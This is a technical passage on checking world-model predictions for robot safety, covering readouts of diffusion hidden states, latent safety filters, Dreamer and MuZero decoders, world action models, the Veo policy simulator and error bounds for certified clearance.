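Their tests use IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks of matched possible and impossible videos. In an impossible video, an object may vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another. A diffusion model normally produces hidden states only for videos it generates, so Esmati and colleagues had to obtain them for existing videos:

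1. The encoder turns the video into a clean latent.
2. Starting from that latent, they run the model's denoising process backwards to noise, usually in 100 steps. Each step computes Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1}), where v is the rate of change that the model predicts for the latent Z at time t.
3. Halfway along this path, they record the hidden states and train a linear readout to classify the video as possible or impossible.

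The readouts were right on 81% of held-out videos for the smallest of three models, Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, when averaged over all layers and both benchmarks. The same test gave 71% for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of a video in latent space. A linear readout on the clean autoencoder latents scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the latents lack the signal and that the transformer constructs it.

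The data-processing inequality contradicts the first half of that conclusion. The backward run is deterministic, so the clean latent and the text prompt determine every hidden state. If the hidden states reveal whether the video is possible, the clean latent and prompt must contain at least as much information about that. The 50% result measures what one kind of readout could extract.

Ghorbani tested this on 360 IntPhys videos. Averaging the latents over time and space reproduced the chance result. Averaging over time discards the order of events, so no readout of the average can detect that an object jumped back and forth. Linear readouts that kept the time axis also stayed near chance.

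Ghorbani then divided the frame into a 4 by 4 grid and computed how much the latent changed between successive frames in each cell, ignoring the direction of the change. This calculation is fixed and needs no training. A linear readout of the result picked out the impossible video in 78% of matched pairs, and adding the grid features raised this to 80%. An object that vanishes causes a sudden local change, and the earlier readouts had apparently missed the size of that change.

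The transformer may still make the signal much easier to use. Ghorbani's best readout was correct for only 62% of single videos, which are harder to judge than pairs. Esmati and colleagues' 81% is also for single videos, but averaged over two benchmarks. Hidden states remain the better input for an engineer who can use only a simple readout.

Esmati and colleagues also found that a faithful reconstruction does not guarantee useful hidden states. When they ran the process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the model could still reproduce the original video with mild quality loss, but the readout's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Looking at the decoded pictures would not have revealed this failure, so engineers who rely on a readout have to test the readout itself.

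### Reading the output with equal care

A diffusion model estimates the noise-free result at every denoising step. Testing whether its hidden states contain information that this estimate lacks requires training equally good readouts on both. Ghorbani did this for models that generate human movement from text prompts such as "a person jumps forward".

These models output the positions of the body's joints, so Ghorbani could compute the physics of each motion exactly, without a detector or depth network. Ghorbani tested two versions of MDM and a third model, MotionDiffuse, and recorded every layer while the models generated 9,000 motions, plus several thousand more from prompts about jumping. Ghorbani then tested whether the readouts could predict properties of the finished motion when the model had completed only 20% of its denoising steps.

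With the usual method, the hidden states appeared to contain more information than the model's estimate. For balance, a linear readout of the best layer in the 50-step MDM had an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for computing balance directly from the estimate and 0.72 for a linear readout of the estimate.

Ghorbani then chose the best of several linear and nonlinear readouts for each input, using held-out prompts. The estimate's readout also received physical quantities computed from the estimated joint positions. For the 50-step MDM, this gave:

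| Property of the finished motion | Estimate only | Layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Whether the body is in flight (AUROC) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

For balance and flight, the hidden states lost their advantage, and adding them to the estimate did not improve it. The same happened with the other two models. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani added to the layer an artificial signal meant to raise R² for balance by 0.005, and the readouts detected it.

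The fall rate of jumps, which is how fast the body accelerates downwards while airborne, is an exception. Adding the layer raised R² by 0.077 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), and by almost the same amount in the other version of MDM. In MotionDiffuse the gain was 0.025 and vanished in one of two repeat fits. In MDM the gain shrank to 0.043 after 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 after 60%. For a short time, MDM's hidden states contained information about the fall rate that none of the tested readouts could recover from its estimate.

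The amount of training data can also change which method performs better. In a pilot study with 64 prompts, computing balance directly from the estimate beat the layer readout, which needed more than 50 training prompts to overtake it. A comparison with a few hundred examples may therefore favour an explicit rule only because the rule needs little or no training data.

Ghorbani's results undermine the common argument that a model's output must lack some information because a trained readout of its hidden states beats a simple reading of that output. They do not show that reading the verdict from hidden states is a bad approach. A linear readout still recovered more from MDM's layers than from its estimate, and small readouts take little compute. A stronger readout might also find information in the layers that the tested ones missed.

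The results also concern a different target from the one a planner needs. Ghorbani's readouts predicted properties of the model's own finished motion, which the output must contain by the last denoising step. A safety verdict depends on facts about the real world, which the output may never contain. Dai and colleagues took their labels from the true map, and without a guard LingBot-World 2.0 passed through or erased the obstacle on most routes. The danger could be read from hidden states just before the collision, but the frames that followed often showed an open path, so those hidden states contain information that a check on the later frames would lack.

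However, the earlier frames also showed the wall, and the depth guard detected it there. Dai and colleagues did not test the estimate of the new chunk that the model already computes in the first denoising pass. An equally careful readout of that estimate would show whether the wall disappears immediately or only as denoising continues.

Ghorbani also tried an explicit check as an early warning for floating, where a generated body stays off the ground without falling. After 20% of denoising, the rule stopped generation if the estimate showed floating. In the 50-step MDM, 80% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 59% of the motions that ended up floating. A trained readout of a hidden layer, set to stop the same number of motions, saved about as much computation. An untrained rule can therefore do about as well as a learned readout when the output consists of exact positions, but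 a 41% miss rate would be far too high for a safety check.

### A robot arm that describes its plans

A checker can also turn latent states into words. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system for a robot arm that picks up a cup, a bag of chips or a fork. A policy proposes 100 action plans, which the system combines into six. A DreamerV3 world model predicts the latent states each plan would produce. A vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, receives those states directly and describes what will happen, for instance that the robot grasps the cup by its handle. The same model reads the six descriptions and picks the plan that best fits the task.

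Wu and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that GPT-4o wrote from decoded pictures. They judged for themselves whether each description matched what the robot did, and report these averages over the cup and bag tasks:

| Input | Reader | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Latents encoded from the real later frames | Llama, fine-tuned | 85% |
| Predicted latents | Llama, fine-tuned | 82% |
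| Real later pictures | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 52% |
| Pictures decoded from predicted latents | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 35% |
| Present picture and planned actions as text | Llama, fine-tuned | 37% |

Llama described 82% of cases correctly from the latents, while GPT-4o described 35% correctly from the decoded pictures. Much of this gap must come from the models rather than the inputs, because GPT-4o reached only 52% even with the real pictures. Llama had been trained on hand-written descriptions of this robot's movements, and GPT-4o had not. Determining which input is better would require also testing a model fine-tuned on decoded pictures.

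GPT-4o did 17 percentage points worse with predictions than with real observations, while Llama did only three points worse. Decoding errors may explain part of this, since they can blur the point where the gripper touches an object. But Llama was trained on predicted latents, so it had already learned to handle the world model's typical errors. The racing car's image evaluator had no such training when it was first given shifted predictions, and it failed badly. In both studies, the model judging the predictions needed training on similar ones.

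The last row shows that the prediction helps. Llama received the same training but had to predict the consequences of the actions itself, and its descriptions were no better than those GPT-4o wrote from decoded pictures.

Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict success or failure directly from the latent states. On the original task descriptions, it did as well as FOREWARN, with success rates of 80% for the cup, 70% for the bag and 70% for the fork. They then changed the requirements in the descriptions, for example by adding that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grasp the rim instead. The classifier's success rates fell to 0%, 10% and 20%, while FOREWARN's were 80%, 70% and 60%.

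The classifier had learned one fixed requirement. FOREWARN first produces a description that does not depend on the requirement, then applies the new instruction to it. The description serves as a decoded output because people can read it and change the rule without retraining. But it covers only what the training descriptions mention. "The robot grasps the rim" gives no clearance in centimetres, and a language model's choice between descriptions is less predictable than an inequality. With only 20 trials per setting, differences of one or two trials mean little, but the classifier's drop on the cup task is far larger.

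### Filters that never decode

Latent safety filters make the whole decision in latent space. Engineers first train a readout ℓ(z) to return a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. They then train a second network to approximate a value V that looks ahead through the world model:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(f(z, a)) over all actions a}.

V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will encounter from z onwards if it always chooses the safest action. When the planner proposes action a, the filter allows it if V(f(z, a)) is above zero. Otherwise, the filter uses the action with the highest value instead.

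The earlier robot is 0.8 m from a wall but needs 1 m to stop, so even with full braking its margin will fall from +0.8 m to −0.2 m. An accurately trained V would already be −0.2 m, and the filter would have started braking earlier. With decoded state vectors, an engineer had to write the braking distance into the rule. A filter learns it from the dynamics, which is useful for failures such as spilling, whose rule is hard to write.

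This design avoids the missing objects, blur and depth errors found in decoded pictures, but errors in the latent dynamics remain. If ℓ wrongly marks one unfamiliar latent state as safe, V may also mark as safe every state from which the robot can reach it. Engineers can't find such an error by looking at pictures, because the filter produces none.

Skipping the decoder also does not help if the latent state lacks the relevant quantity. In the cooking tasks of Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, an ordinary camera could not show the temperature directly. By the data-processing inequality, neither a decoder nor a filter can recover information from the latent state that the world model's inputs never contained.

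Changing the rule also takes more work than with a decoded output. To raise the required clearance from zero to 10 cm, engineers may have to relabel the training data and retrain both networks. They can avoid part of this by training readouts to predict physical quantities instead of verdicts. JEPA-Shield, for example, reads future positions from latent rollouts and applies hand-written constraints to them. NoPeWorld's readout predicts clearance in metres, but the system decides by the safety probability. To use the predicted clearance in an explicit rule, engineers would first have to measure its error, as they would for a decoded position.

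## Does the planner act on what the decoder shows?

Latent safety filters and most planners that use latent world models choose actions without decoding anything. If such a system has a decoder, its images are usually only for human viewers or a separate check. They can show where the model predicts a plan will lead, but not why the planner chose it. The exceptions are systems that derive actions from predicted frames or from the latents behind those frames.

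### Where a Dreamer agent gets its actions

DreamerV3 works with a state in two parts: a latent zₜ for the current picture and a memory mₜ of earlier latents and actions. At each step, the agent makes three computations:

1. A sequence model updates the memory from mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action.
2. The encoder computes zₜ from the memory and the new picture.
3. A network called the actor reads mₜ and zₜ and outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples one.

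The decoder also takes mₜ and zₜ as input, but no other component uses its pictures, so deleting it after training would not change any action.

The actor doesn't learn from pictures either. During training, the model starts from a stored experience and predicts up to 16 latent steps. At each step, separate networks, or heads, read the latent state and predict the reward r, the probability c that the episode continues, and the value v, which is the total reward still to come. Hafner and colleagues combine these into a return:

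Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards, and λ balances the predicted value against the rest of the imagined rollout. Training makes actions more likely if their return exceeds the predicted value. Every term in the formula comes from latent states.

The decoder matters during training. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from adjusting the latent representation, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. But *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a variant that learns without the reconstruction loss.

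DreamerV3 also does no lookahead when it acts, so there is no scored plan to decode at run time. To check the next ten steps, an engineer has to run the model forward with the actor's actions and decode the result. That rollout is a forecast of what the policy will do, but the actor does not use it to choose actions.

### Two rollouts with the same picture

Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The decoder draws a robot in a corridor, z₁ metres from the left end, and does not use z₂. Each rollout has one step, and the planner picks the rollout with the highest value of z₁ + 5z₂. The safety rule requires the robot to stay to the left of a line at 3 m.

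| Rollout | z₁ | z₂ | Decoded picture | Check | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | robot at 2 m | safe | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | robot at 2 m | safe | 7 |
| C | 4 | 0 | robot at 4 m | unsafe | 4 |

A and B look identical, but the planner ranks B first and A last. We can't tell from the pictures whether the number z₂ stands for something useful that a single picture doesn't show, such as the robot's speed, or is a quirk of training that happens to raise the score.

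The decoder can also show something that the planner ignores. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel score a plan only by how close its last predicted latent is to the goal's latent. A plan that drives through a post and a plan that drives around it get the same score if they end in the same latent state. The decoded frames in between would show the difference, so checking them covers something that the planner's score leaves out.

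### Directions that the decoder ignores

The corridor example carries over to latents of any size. If the decoder is linear, it multiplies z by a matrix D. Take a direction v in latent space with Dv = 0. Then

D(z + v) = Dz,

so moving the latent along v leaves the decoded output unchanged. If the planner's score is w·z, the same move changes the score by w·v. In the example, v is (0, 1), w is (1, 5), and the score changes by 5.

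A decoder that outputs only a few physical quantities is insensitive to most directions in the latent space. If a linear decoder turns a latent of 192 numbers into two coordinates and a heading, the latent can change along at least 189 independent directions without changing the output. For a nonlinear decoder, the same is true of very small changes around any given latent.

A decoder that outputs pictures has far more outputs than inputs, so it need not ignore any latent direction completely, but moving along some directions can barely change the picture. Suppose the corridor decoder placed the robot at z₁ + 0.01z₂ metres. The robot would then appear 1 cm further along in B than in A, which is a quarter of a pixel at 4 cm per pixel, but the scores would still differ by 5.

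A reconstruction loss can limit how much latents differ in ways that do not appear in their decoded pictures. Suppose the encoder takes one picture at a time and the decoder reproduces every picture perfectly. If two encoded latents decode to the same picture, they must both have come from that picture, so they are the same latent.

Real systems only partly meet these conditions. Reconstructions are imperfect, so latents that differ only in a small object may decode to the same picture. The argument also doesn't cover predicted latents, which may not match any latent the encoder would produce. Dreamer's memory can also differ between two moments that look alike.

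Dreamer's training also penalizes information in zₜ that the memory doesn't predict, but only above 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per step. A yes-or-no flag takes at most one bit, so it can fit below that threshold. Since the reward head also shapes the latents, training may keep a flag that helps predict reward even if it never appears in the decoded output.

A decoder fitted after the world model is trained does not constrain the latents. *DINO-WM* describes its decoder as optional. The model in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) is an intermediate case. A linear decoder must be able to reconstruct the features of a large pretrained vision network from its latents, but a separate decoder turns those features into pictures only for visualization.

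### Checking a plan without knowing the reason for it

A check can still judge the predicted outcome. It passes B because the model predicts the robot at 2 m, and the five points that z₂ added to the score don't affect this verdict. If the decoder draws positions accurately, the verdict is as reliable as the model's prediction of z₁.

The pictures are much weaker evidence about the planner itself. Suppose that in 100 tests, the planner always picked plans whose pictures show clearance from the post. Its score may have rewarded clearance, or it may have rewarded z₂, which happened to be high on the clear routes. In a new building where z₂ and clearance no longer go together, a planner that scores plans by z₂ could start picking ones that hit the post. A check on each new plan could still catch them, but the 100 safe pictures would have given false confidence in the planner.

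To investigate why the planner made a choice, an engineer can change the latent and check whether the ranking changes. Raising z₂ by 1 while holding z₁ fixed leaves the picture unchanged, so if the ranking changes, something not in the picture influenced it.

If a system discards every plan that fails the check, the decoder does affect its actions, but only by ruling plans out. Discarding C leaves A and B, and the planner picks B because of z₂, just as before. A planner that searches through many plans may also end up with one that the check wrongly passes.

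### Strong play from poor pictures

MuZero chooses moves by tree search. It predicts the latent states that many action sequences lead to, estimates the value of each state, and averages those values to score the next move. Guei and colleagues added a decoder that influenced the latent states during training, but the search does not use the decoded images.

In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, they varied the weight of the decoder's loss in training:

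| Weight of decoder loss | Decoded pictures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly incorrect | 384 |
| 15 | mostly incorrect | 382 |
| 25 | substantially better | 359 |
| 35 | substantially better | 359 |

These runs also used a loss that aligns predicted latents with encoded ones. Without it, the scores ranged from 331 to 367 and again showed no clear trend. Scores were not higher when the decoded images were better.

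*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports a similar result for MuZero in five other environments. Adding a reconstruction loss made the model more accurate but left performance roughly unchanged.

In Breakout, Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball even from encoded latents, before the model had predicted anything. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The latent presumably contained the ball's position in a form the decoder didn't recover. A rule about the distance between ball and paddle could not have been checked on the decoded images.

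The decoded Atari rollouts decayed faster, mostly in small and moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. By step 20, the Go and Gomoku boards were blurry too.

In Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row, MuZero's predicted values can be right even when the decoded boards are not. MuZero's search does not enforce the rules beyond the first move, so the search tree contained impossible positions, such as those where play continued after one side had already won. The boards decoded from these positions were blurry, but the predicted values still indicated the correct winner for about ten further steps.

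Averaging also protects the planner from errors. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew with depth, but the average of 15 or 30 such values was much more accurate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A clearance check instead takes the minimum over all steps, so one wrong frame can change the result. A rollout can therefore be accurate enough for planning but not for a safety check.

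### Good pictures from models that plan badly

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM with several frozen encoders and trained a decoder for each version. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. They measured how similar the decoded rollouts were to the true frames using LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images and gives lower scores to more similar images.

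| Encoder | LPIPS of decoded rollouts | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.002 | 12% |
| R3M | 0.008 | 34% |
| DINOv2, one vector per image | 0.004 | 58% |
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 0.0016 | 96% |

The version with the ResNet encoder produced the second-best pictures and the worst plans. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor planning to the loss of spatial detail when an encoder compresses the whole image into one vector. The agent is small, so its position may barely affect LPIPS. Alternatively, the ResNet latents may contain the position, but distances between them may not reflect how far the agent is from its goal. The decoded pictures would look fine in either case.

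Picture quality and planning success improve together to some extent. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block into place, Zhou and colleagues increased the training data from 200 to 18,500 recordings. LPIPS fell from 0.056 to 0.005 and success rose from 8% to 92%. But between 5,000 and 18,500 recordings, LPIPS fell only from 0.007 to 0.005, while success rose from 72% to 92%.

On the same task, the planner succeeded 80% of the time when the decoder's loss also trained the dynamics and 92% when it did not. If each rate comes from 50 trials, as in the paper's main test, the difference is six successes, which is only weak evidence that reconstruction harms planning.

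LeWorldModel's decoder gets less information, because it reconstructs the whole scene from a single vector of 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues also measured how the model's prediction error changed when an object was suddenly altered. The error rose significantly in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object changed colour. This suggests that colour has little effect on latent distances, which the planner minimizes. A decoder could still turn a small latent difference into a clearly visible change of colour.

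*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes image decoders for models built on the frozen vision networks V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2. The researchers trained these decoders on encoded features and used them to display successful high-level plans. These images can help a reader understand the method, but they don't show whether a failing plan would have looked different.

### The round-trip test

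Hansen and Wang's decode-and-encode signal can be extended to find out whether a picture contains what the planner relies on. Their signal is the latent gap, the distance between a predicted latent ẑ and its re-encoded version z′. A round-trip test also compares the planner's scores V for the two:

value gap = |V(ẑ) − V(z′)|.

The value gap indicates whether the difference matters to the planner.

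Suppose the encoder in the corridor example always sets z₂ to 0, because the picture contains no information about it. Rollout B's original latent, (2, 1), decodes to a robot at 2 m, and the encoder maps that picture to (2, 0). The latent gap is 1 and the value gap is 5. With the re-encoded latents, the planner would rank C first, so its choice of B depended on something missing from the picture. If the planner had scored only z₁, the latent gap would still be 1, but the value gap would be 0.

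The test can fail to detect hidden information. If z₂ was always 1 in training when the robot stood at 2 m, the encoder may have learned to fill in that value, and B would come back unchanged. The test also misses an obstacle that is in neither the latent nor the picture, and it passes a future that is wrong but consistent, as with the misplaced box.

This test can also raise false alarms. The encoder may process a blurry picture incorrectly even if the picture shows everything relevant. A single picture doesn't show speed, so an encoder that takes several frames needs several decoded frames. MuZero's Atari encoder takes the last eight frames and the actions. Guei and colleagues' decoder outputs only the current frame, so a tester would have to decode eight successive latents and add the planned actions.

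Guei and colleagues made a related comparison without the decoder. They encoded the real later frame and compared its latent and value with the predicted ones. This measures errors in the dynamics, but it can't show what a decoded picture leaves out, and it requires a frame that a planner doesn't have yet.

### World action models

In a world action model, a robot's actions can depend directly on a predicted visual future. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the usual design as

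p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv,

where o is the current observation, l the instruction, v the predicted visual future and a the sequence of actions. Some models first predict v and then infer the actions that would bring it about, a step called inverse dynamics. Others generate video and actions together.

In Yuan and colleagues' versions of these models, v consists of latents from a video autoencoder. The action network takes the predicted latents directly as input, so changing them can change the robot's action. The robot can act without decoding any frames, so removing the pixel decoder can't change what it does.

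Yuan and colleagues compared four versions of their model on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks:

| Version | Future prediction while acting | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | video first, then actions | 91.3% |
| Joint | video and actions together | 90.6% |
| Fast-WAM | none | 91.8% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | none | 83.8% |

In the Fast-WAM experiments, video prediction helped considerably as a training task, but not when the model did it while acting. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions from the latent of the current observation.

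*iWAM* (November 2026) reports that Fast-WAM matched the inverse-dynamics version under familiar conditions but fell well behind on unseen tasks and environments. The predicted future therefore seems to matter most when the robot faces situations outside its training.

*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) presents LAWA, a model that predicts actions together with a short code for the coming change in the scene, without generating video. Anyone who wanted to see the predicted future behind an action would have to generate a video separately, and the robot would not have used that video.

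In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) give an example in which changing the predicted future changed the action. They started the inverse-dynamics version of Fast-WAM from the same state with the instruction "pick up the cup" and varied how strongly the instruction influenced the video prediction. The predicted arm continued its old task at low strength, but at high strength it grasped the cup and the model produced the matching actions.

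The action network reads the current latent and the instruction as well as the predicted future, so its actions need not follow that prediction. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the predicted future was correct but the actions did not follow it. Such a plan would pass a check on the predicted frames, so the actions need to be tested separately.

The FAVOR system tests whether the robot is following the prediction. It decodes and stores the predicted frames, then compares each with the real camera image for that moment. A trained verifier distinguished failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.956 for pixel error. After an alarm, a vision-language model uses the decoded frame and the current camera image to generate a short corrective instruction, so the decoded frame influences the robot from that point.

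The effect on task success was small, an increase from 97.85% to 98.10% on the LIBERO benchmark. The comparison also detects only departures from the prediction, so if the robot collides as the model predicted, the frames match and the collision goes undetected.

### Robot policies inside a video simulator

In a test system that Google DeepMind published in December 2025, a robot policy acts on generated video frames. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras will see, given the current views and a series of robot poses. The policy takes the camera frames and an instruction and outputs movements, Veo generates the resulting frames, and those frames become the policy's next input. Each test lasts eight seconds.

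Veo works on latents internally, but the policy needs the decoded frames because it takes camera images as input. An object that Veo draws by mistake can therefore change what the policy does. In one example, Veo added a new object to the scene while the gripper was handling another.

| System | What determines the action | Pixels or latents? | Would deleting the pixel decoder change actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
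| DreamerV3 | actor | latents | no, after training |
| MuZero | search over predicted values | latents | no, after training |
| DINO-WM, LeWorldModel | distance to the goal's latent | latents | no |
| Fast-WAM | current observation | latents | no |
| Fast-WAM, inverse dynamics | predicted future and current observation | latents | no |
| Drive-WM | rewards computed from generated frames | pixels | yes |
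| Veo evaluation | policy reading generated frames | pixels | yes |

Choromanski and colleagues compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials. They tested eight versions of the policy under familiar conditions, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each generated video showed success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones.

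They then edited the first image to change the background, add a small or large distracting object, or introduce an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. This correlation is based on few data points, since there are only a few kinds of change.

The reported mean maximum rank violation is 0.06. For each kind of change, this metric takes the largest real difference in success between that kind and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. Averaged over all kinds of change, this difference was about six percentage points.

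These correlations concern task success. To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour, keeping only scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the request. In the videos, the robot touched a person's hand when asked to quickly grab a red block, and when asked to close a laptop, it closed it while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. When they recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

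The simulator can therefore reveal real hazards before anyone is at risk. But the published safety results are examples of unsafe behaviour found in simulation, and they don't include a false safe rate. To estimate one, researchers would also have to recreate scenes in which the generated video looked safe. Scenes involving contact would need particular attention, because Choromanski and colleagues say the simulator is still weak at contact-rich interactions, especially with small objects.

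## What does a passed check certify, and under which assumptions?

A passed check establishes the output claim, that the decoded states satisfy the rule. To establish the world claim, that the true states satisfy it too, engineers must also bound how far a decoded state can be from the true one and require enough extra clearance to cover that error. Researchers have obtained such bounds by proof and by measurement. Each bound holds only under assumptions, and a planner that searches for the best-looking plan can easily violate them.

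### From decoded clearance to real clearance

Suppose the decoder outputs a state vector x̂ₜ = D(ẑₜ) that lies within a distance eₜ of the true state xₜ. Suppose also that the margin h is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the state changes the margin by at most L times as much. Then

h(xₜ) ≥ h(x̂ₜ) − L·eₜ.

If the decoded margin is larger than L·eₜ at every step, the real margin is positive at those steps, so the world claim holds there. Ruling out collisions between steps still requires the separate correction for gaps between frames.

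For the disc-shaped robot and a post in a known place, L is 1, because moving the robot by 1 cm changes its clearance by at most 1 cm. If the decoder also has to locate the post, the two position errors can add up, so errors of 3 cm for the robot and 2 cm for the post can make the clearance wrong by 5 cm. For rules that include speed, L depends on the speed. Under the braking rule, gap − v²/4 > 0, an error of 0.1 m/s changes the margin by about 10 cm at 2 m/s and about 50 cm at 10 m/s.

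The error eₜ has two parts. With zₜ = E(oₜ), the encoded latent of the real picture at step t, the triangle inequality gives

‖D(ẑₜ) − xₜ‖ ≤ ‖D(zₜ) − xₜ‖ + ‖D(ẑₜ) − D(zₜ)‖ ≤ ε + K·dₜ.

Here ε is the decoder's largest error on encoded latents, and dₜ = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖ is the latent drift, the distance between the predicted and encoded latents. K is the decoder's sensitivity, the most its output can change per unit of latent distance.

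Drift builds up over the rollout. If the latent dynamics can stretch an existing difference by a factor of up to a, and each prediction adds a new error of up to b, then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ a·dₜ + b.

The rollout starts from a real picture, so d₀ = 0 and, for any a other than 1,

dₜ ≤ b(aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1).

Take L = 1, a decoder error of ε = 0.05 m, K = 1 (one metre per unit of latent distance), a = 1.1 and b = 0.01. The check then needs this much decoded clearance:

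| Step | Latent drift, at most | Required clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 m |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 m |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.21 m |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.62 m |
| 30 | 1.64 | 1.69 m |

In the ceiling-camera example, the robot clears the post by 5 cm at step five, but the check requires 11 cm. The check therefore has to reject the plan, even though the plan is safe if the model is right.

On long plans, the growth factor a affects the required clearance most. Halving the decoder error reduces the clearance at step 30 only from 1.69 m to 1.67 m. Halving b reduces it to 0.87 m, and lowering a from 1.1 to 1.05 reduces it to 0.71 m. If a were below 1, the drift would level off. Engineers can also have the robot replan often, since each new camera picture resets the drift to zero. The robot can then rely on the smaller clearances of the early steps, if it can brake to a stop within them.

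The core of the rollout claim is that the margin is positive in every true state that the encoder would map to ẑₜ. This holds if the decoded margin exceeds L·ε. To cover nearby latents too, the decoded margin must be slightly larger, by an amount proportional to K. The world claim also needs the drift term, because the real future may lead to a different latent from the predicted one. The post hidden behind a lamp makes ε large because the decoder gives a single answer for two possible states, so its error for at least one of them is at least half the distance between them.

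These constants are all worst cases. Tests on recorded data show the largest error so far, but an unfamiliar obstacle may produce a larger one. Multiplying the sensitivities of the decoder's layers gives a safe upper limit for K, but it is often far too high to use. If each of five layers can at most double a difference, the product is 32, even if the true sensitivity is close to 1. With K = 32, the required clearance at step 10 is 5.15 m.

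### Why a bound on pixel error is not enough

Developers usually measure a decoder's error in pixel values, but the derivation requires it in metres. Leaving out the bright nine-pixel box from the earlier example changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of √9 = 3, slightly less than making the whole picture 5% brighter. A bound of 3.2 on the pixel error would allow either mistake.

Pixel error doesn't measure how far an object has moved either. If the decoder shifts the box by three pixels, or 12 cm, nine pixels stop showing the box and nine others start showing it, so the pixel error is √18, or about 4.2. The error is the same if the decoder shifts the box by two metres.

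A pixel error below 3 on every frame would rule out a missing bright box, but this standard is hard to meet. The robot model of Chen, Li and colleagues had a much larger error late in its rollouts. The limit also depends on contrast, since leaving out a dark grey box with a brightness of 0.2 changes the picture by only 0.6.

To obtain eₜ, engineers have to compare decoded positions with true ones, for example from a motion-tracking system or a simulator. If the decoder outputs a picture, the comparison has to include the detector that finds the objects in it. A small change in pixels can then cause a large change in state, because the detector omits an object when its confidence falls just below the threshold.

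### Proving safety for every picture a generator can produce

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing camera. The safety rule required the aircraft to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. The study used formal analysis, which calculates limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs instead of testing individual ones.

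The controller's input is a picture of 8 by 16 pixels, and nobody can write down which of all possible 128-pixel pictures look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two random inputs for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They joined the generator to the controller, which gave a single network from four numbers to a steering command, and analysed it as follows:

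1. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause.
3. Known equations of motion gave all the cells that the aircraft could reach next.
4. A cell counted as safe if no chain of reachable cells led off the runway.

The analysis proved that with this controller, an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds.

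The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To estimate how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated picture closest to each of the 10,000 training pictures, using Euclidean pixel distance. They note that a distance of one can mean that a single pixel has turned from white to black, although the error is usually spread over the whole picture. One version of the generator produced only views between the centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered the controller's behaviour on views with a dash. They used a better version. All training pictures came from one 200 m stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

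This generator replaces only the camera. The equations of motion are known, so there is no learned latent rollout, and the drift term that dominated the long plans above is absent.

### Adding a measured error to the proof

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the random inputs. Those inputs have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range of values a proof should cover, and a wide range makes the calculated set of images much larger than necessary. The paper's decoder turns each state into exactly one 96 by 96 pixel image.

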